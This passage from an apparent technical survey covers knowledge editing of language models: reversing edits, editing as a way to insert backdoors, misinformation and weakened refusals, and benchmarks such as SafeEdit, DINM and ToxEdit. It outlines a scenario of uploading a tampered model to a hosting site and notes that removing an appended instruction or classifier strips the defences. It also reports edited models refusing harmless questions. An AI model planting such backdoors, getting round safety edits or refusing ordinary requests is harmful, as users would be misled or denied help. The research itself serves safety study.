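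Reversal applies more widely but is incomplete. The success rates given earlier were for undoing single ROME edits. When Youssef and colleagues tried to reverse batches of 1,000 MEMIT edits, the best rates were 67% on Mistral-7B, 59% on GPT-J and 47% on Qwen2.5-7B. The method also removes new answers more reliably than it restores old ones. On Llama-3-8B, for example, the best reversal of single ROME edits removed about 94% of the new answers but restored a smaller share of the original ones.

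A high reversal rate makes it easier to repair a tampered model, but it also means that information someone tried to delete with an edit may be recoverable.

### Editing as a means of attack

Editing takes few resources, which makes it attractive for misuse as well as for safety. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks* that many methods need only one example per fact, that free software makes them easy to apply, and that an edited model runs at the same speed as before. Researchers have already used editing to plant misinformation, increase bias, weaken refusals and insert backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's output. In one experiment, editing a single gender-biased sentence into Llama-3 made it more biased in most other categories too.

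An attacker could add such an edit to a model that really is better at, say, summarizing news, and upload it to a public site as a news summarizer. These sites usually don't verify how contributors made their models. A user who notices a false answer will probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

Youssef and colleagues also answer the objection that editing damages models too much to be a useful weapon. They reply that researchers have fixed some of the worst failures, such as single ROME edits that made a model collapse. The evidence that long runs of edits damage models is also less reassuring than it seems, because an attacker may need only one edit. Another objection is that most people use commercial models whose weights outsiders cannot access. Youssef and colleagues respond that journalists and organizations with private data often prefer models they can run themselves, and that an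 employee could tamper with a commercial model.

Later training can't be relied on to remove backdoors inserted by editing. The position paper cites work in which such backdoors survived fine-tuning. Later training may also undo legitimate corrections. The title of a 2025 paper by Cheng, Youssef and colleagues describes editing and later adaptation as a "fragile coexistence". Developers who fine-tune an edited model need to retest its corrections afterwards.

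Youssef and colleagues want hosting sites to verify how contributors modified a model, and suggest badges for those who declare their edits. In *REPAIR*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call on developers to use authenticated edit workflows, so that only authorized people can change a model, and to log and review each edit and test for side effects.

Their own editing method, REPAIR, shows why a log of edits cannot replace testing. It stores edits in side copies of some weights, checks them as it goes, and discards and retrains the copies that make too many errors. After 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, it scored 68% for reliability and 89% for locality, the best overall balance among the methods compared. A complete log of those edits would still include roughly 320 corrections that the model did not give when asked.

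## Detoxifying a model by editing: SafeEdit and later tests

Wang and colleagues built SafeEdit to measure whether a single safety edit also protects a model against harmful requests it was not edited on. They proposed an editing method called DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring).

### What SafeEdit measures

SafeEdit covers nine categories of unsafe content: offensiveness, bias, physical harm, mental harm, illegal activity, unethical conduct, privacy violations, pornography and sensitive political material. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 60 harmful questions for each category, 540 in all, and gathered 48 attack prompts, mostly role-play instructions. The test set pairs each of 90 of the questions with each of 15 of the attack prompts, for a total of 1,350 items.

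For each item, they edit a copy of the original model and check its response to that item. They then try four variations:

- the same question with no attack prompt
- the same question in a different attack prompt
- a different question in the same attack prompt
- a different question in a different attack prompt

The defence rate is the share of responses that a classifier labels safe. Wang and colleagues trained this classifier on human-labelled responses, and it reached about 97% accuracy. They also measured fluency, general-knowledge question answering and news summarization to see what else the edit changes.

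### How DINM works

DINM edits the model with a single example, in four steps.

1. **Find the layer.** Run the example's safe and unsafe responses through the model and compare its internal states, h, after each layer. Choose the layer where the distance ‖h(safe) − h(unsafe)‖ is largest.
2. **Choose the weights.** Within that layer, select the second matrix of the feed-forward part, which controls the layer's output. Freeze all other weights.
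3. **Tune the matrix.** Take ten gradient steps to reduce the loss L = 0.1·Lₑ + L꜀. Lₑ is the negative log-probability of the safe response, so it falls as that response becomes more likely. L꜀ measures how far the model's predictions on an ordinary question have drifted from the original model's.
4. **Append an instruction.** Add a fixed sentence to the end of every request, both during tuning and afterwards. It begins "If the user's request is reasonable, give the correct answer".

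On Mistral-7B, the search for a layer to edit selected the last of the 32 layers for all 1,350 items, so always editing the last layer would have given the same results. The choice of layer still matters, because editing the second-to-last layer instead lowered the average defence rate from 96.55% to 77.57%.

### Gains and costs

These are the main results, in per cent except for summarization, which is a word-overlap score out of 100:

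| Model | Defence, average of the four variations | Defence, new question and new attack | Question answering | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, original | 43.51 | 21.15 | 55.15 | 22.29 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, DINM | 86.74 | 77.54 | 53.37 | 20.22 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 47.30 | 48.70 | 51.24 | 16.43 |
| Mistral-7B, DINM | 96.84 | 93.59 | 47.53 | 13.01 |

The gains also spread to other categories of harmful request. After an edit on one category, Mistral-7B refused more than 95% of attacks in every other category, and LLaMA2-7B-Chat refused more than 70%.

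The losses in the table come from a single edit, the mildest of three that Wang and colleagues tried on Mistral-7B, each using a different example. The question-answering score fell from 51.24% to 47.53% with that edit, and to 44.56% and 36.56% with the other two. Part of the loss comes from the edited models refusing harmless questions. When asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, they usually apologized and said they had no opinions. Wang and colleagues also report that DINM often makes a model repeat the same sentence.

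Even so, DINM did far less damage to Mistral-7B than two standard kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on safe responses, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to prefer safe responses to unsafe ones. Question answering fell to 10.25% after SFT and 6.12% after DPO, but averaged 42.88% across the three DINM edits. DINM also had the highest defence rate, 97.12%, compared with 87.53% for SFT and 93.70% for DPO.

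This comparison is probably too favourable to editing. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the SFT and DPO training used only adversarial requests, and mixing in ordinary ones might have prevented much of the loss. The advantage disappears on LLaMA2-7B-Chat, which had already had safety training. Question answering on that model was 54.63% after SFT, 50.14% after DPO and 51.62% after DINM. DINM's defence rate there is uncertain, because it is 92.20% in the comparison with SFT and DPO but averages 88.23% across the separate results for the three edits. Both figures are above DPO's 84.20%.

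### How much of the gain comes from the edit

Wang and colleagues tested the appended instruction and the edit separately. The last column below shows the average defence rate across the edited item and its four variations.

| Model and setup | New question, same attack | New question, new attack | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, original | 46.59 | 21.15 | 43.70 |
| LLaMA2, instruction only | 63.41 | 55.33 | 64.75 |
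| LLaMA2, edit only | 98.91 | 52.17 | 81.74 |
| LLaMA2, both | 96.55 | 77.54 | 88.59 |
| Mistral, original | 43.26 | 48.70 | 46.10 |
| Mistral, instruction only | 62.22 | 74.81 | 71.64 |
| Mistral, edit only | 95.40 | 60.60 | 80.33 |
| Mistral, both | 99.56 | 93.59 | 96.55 |

The instruction alone gave about half of the total gain on both models. The edit alone did better on average, reaching about 80%, but most of its effect was against the attack prompt used in the edit. When both the question and the attack were new, the instruction alone beat the edit alone by 3 percentage points on LLaMA2 and 14 on Mistral.

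Anyone who runs the edited model on their own computer can leave out the instruction. On Mistral, the defence rate against new questions in new attacks would then fall from 93.59% to 60.60%, only 12 percentage points above the original model. This weakens one of the main arguments for editing, that a change to the weights is permanent.

### Whether DINM erases anything

Wang and colleagues suggest that SFT and DPO leave a model's "toxic regions" in place and bypass them, while DINM partly erases them. To test this, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that finds a direction in the model's internal states associated with toxic comments. They measured how similar the edited layer's weights were to that direction. DINM reduced this similarity by 2.72%, while SFT and DPO hardly changed it.

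A reduction of 2.72% is far too small to count as erasure, and similarity to a probe is only an indirect sign of what the weights do. Wang and colleagues also found that SFT and DPO changed the signals entering the matrix, while DINM did not. But DINM freezes everything before the matrix, so those signals could not have changed for the same input. Wang and colleagues call their explanation "hypothetical" and say that DINM reduces toxicity only to a certain extent.

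The SafeEdit researchers tested the edited models against new attack prompts but did not try to reverse the edits from the weights. Later researchers did try this with ROME and MEMIT. The SafeEdit results therefore show that the edited models refuse more often, but not that they have lost the ability to give harmful answers.

### Whether Li's findings apply

Most of Zhoubo Li's figures don't transfer to detoxification. The most striking ones come from ROME and MEMIT, which Wang and colleagues say can't be applied directly to this task because both methods need an explicit subject.

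A safety edit is supposed to spread widely, whereas an edit in Li's tests should leave nearby true answers unchanged. Measures such as Tied Fact Damage therefore have no obvious equivalent here.

Li's more general point that a standard test can miss damage close to the edit does apply. The harmless cases closest to a safety edit are ordinary requests for help, which SafeEdit's trivia and summarization tests largely leave out.

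Both kinds of editing also raise the question of what happens when edits accumulate. Gu and colleagues call sequential editing, in which each edit builds on all the earlier ones, one of the field's most practically important tasks. Developers who patch a model whenever someone finds a new attack would be editing sequentially. Wang and colleagues tested one edit at a time and left sequential editing to future work.

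### Broken output that counts as safe

Two other groups have since tested DINM. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar describe their May 2026 paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, as a comprehensive replication study, but they replicate DExperts, which steers a model's choice of words during generation, and discuss DINM only as related work.

In the broadest test, *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (February 2026), Ming Dong and four colleagues applied DINM and FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, to six models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Many responses that counted as safe were meaningless, such as the word "Car" repeated. They call this pseudo-detoxification, meaning that the model avoids harmful output only because it has stopped producing sensible text.

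On 50 SafeEdit items, strong DINM edits eliminated nearly all unsafe responses but made most of the models' output severely repetitive. Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B produced almost nothing but repetition. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe responses without a noticeable problem.

The learning rate, which controls the size of each tuning step, was high for some of these models. It was 50 times the rate Wang and colleagues had used for Mistral-7B, though the same as their rate for LLaMA2-7B-Chat. Dong and colleagues therefore also tried five learning rates and between 1 and 15 steps. Stronger edits generally produced fewer unsafe responses and more repetition. On Mistral-7B, weaker edits caused less repetition but did not remove enough unsafe responses to be useful. That result is hard to reconcile with the 96.84% defence rate Wang and colleagues reported at the lowest of the five learning rates.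 The two groups used different safety classifiers, which may explain part of the gap.

Wang and colleagues had disclosed the repetition, but their defence rate did not penalize it. In their published examples, the edited Mistral-7B typically refuses and then repeats a sentence from the refusal. This output is poor but still a refusal, unlike a string of "Car". Dong and colleagues' repetition detector checks for repeated phrases and for loops at the end of a response, so it could flag both kinds of output. Because their failure counts combine repetitive responses with unsafe ones, they are a better measure of whether a model is usable than of whether it is dangerous.

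### Ten safety edits in a row

Dong and colleagues then edited each model on ten harmful requests in turn, without resetting it, and tested it on all ten after every edit. The number of failures should have fallen steadily if the edits worked together, but with DINM it did so only on Llama2-7B.

Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B became much more repetitive as the edits accumulated. Ministral-8B did not become repetitive, but its edits interfered with one another and it gave more unsafe responses. Qwen2-7B, the best model in the earlier test, improved at first but got worse after more than eight edits.

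Each of the ten edits trains the model to refuse a harmful request. They don't contradict one another, so their interference is not knowledge conflict in Li's sense. Edits can therefore interfere even when they share an aim, and checking for logical contradictions beforehand, as OneEdit does for facts, would not prevent this.

The experiment used only ten requests in one random order. Dong and colleagues argue that a robust method should not depend on the order, so one failure is enough to show a weakness. That is reasonable, but one order can't show how often such failures occur or whether eight edits is a typical limit. Dong and colleagues also did not test the obvious alternative of tuning the model on all ten examples together.

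### Factual edits and safety

Edits that have nothing to do with safety might also weaken a model's safeguards. In an early study, *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024), Qi Li and six coauthors, none of whom worked on Zhoubo Li's paper, applied up to 1,000 factual edits one after another. They concluded that even dozens of edits can compromise safety.

There is little evidence for this. Qi Li and colleagues tested edited models on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model picks true answers over common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, which asks it to classify statements as hateful or not. They did not measure whether the models refused harmful requests. On Llama2-7B-Chat, 20 ROME edits lowered the TruthfulQA score from 30.2% to 29.1%, and 50 edits lowered it to 25.0%. With MEND, the score was 29.5% even after 1,000 edits.

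After 100 ROME edits, the TruthfulQA score had recovered to 29.7%, but the model had not become safe again. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had dropped from 45.2% to 0.07%, so it was barely working. Qi Li and colleagues suggest that such recoveries reflect severe damage to the model's knowledge. As with pseudo-detoxification, a broken model can do well on a safety test.

Their results suggest that long runs of factual edits damage models in general and may also make them less safe. A developer who has made dozens of factual corrections should therefore test again whether the model refuses harmful requests.

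### Other languages

Translating a harmful request into another language can get past a model's safeguards, so a safety edit made in English should also work in other languages. Dong and colleagues translated 100 test items into Spanish, French, Chinese, Bengali, Hindi, Thai, Malay and Vietnamese.

When the editing and testing languages were the same, only DINM on Qwen2-7B worked consistently. DINM was much less effective on the other models, particularly in Bengali and Hindi. Edits made in English also transferred poorly to other languages, again with Qwen2-7B as the main exception.

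That exception is large. Human reviewers judged 90 of Qwen2-7B's 100 Chinese responses unsafe before editing. They judged 3 unsafe after DINM edits in Chinese and 2 after DINM edits in English. After FT-M edits in English, the model still gave 41 unsafe responses in Chinese. Whether an edit carries over to another language therefore depends on both the model and the method. The test's 100 items are too few to measure small differences between languages.

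### Refusals of harmless requests

In *Adaptive Detoxification*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tackled the other main problem with DINM, which is that it makes models refuse ordinary requests. They added a test to SafeEdit that gives the edited and original models the same harmless instructions and scores how similar their answers are in meaning, with 100 being a perfect match.

The ToxEdit method keeps the model's original weights and adds an edited copy of one matrix. A small classifier uses the model's internal state partway through processing to classify the request as harmful or not. Requests it flags as harmful go through the edited copy, and all others go through the original.

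| Model | DINM, defence | DINM, similarity | ToxEdit, defence | ToxEdit, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 99.40 | 3.92 | 98.55 | 95.36 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 86.74 | 13.55 | 98.68 | 98.02 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 73.95 | 66.16 | 97.96 | 94.62 |

DINM's similarity scores on the two LLaMA models are very low. Rephrasing a helpful answer would lower the score somewhat, but a score of 3.92 means that almost nothing of the original answers remained. When asked what to feed a sick girlfriend, the edited LLaMA3 apologized repeatedly and gave no suggestions. Yet its score on general-knowledge questions fell only from 64.83% to 62.98%. SafeEdit's original tests would have missed nearly all of this damage.

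In ToxEdit, the classifier protects ordinary answers. When Lu and colleagues removed it and sent every request through the edited copy, LLaMA3's similarity score fell from 95.36 to 6.71, while its defence rate rose slightly. The edit itself was therefore no more precise than DINM's.

ToxEdit also depends on how well the classifier detects harmful requests. With training data from outside SafeEdit, ToxEdit's defence rate stayed close to 100%, but similarity fell to about 65. An attack that the classifier misses would reach the unedited weights. Someone who has downloaded the model could also remove the classifier and use those weights. ToxEdit is therefore better suited to a model that the developer runs than to one whose weights are public. Lu and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and they report that ToxEdit still sometimes produces repeated sentences.
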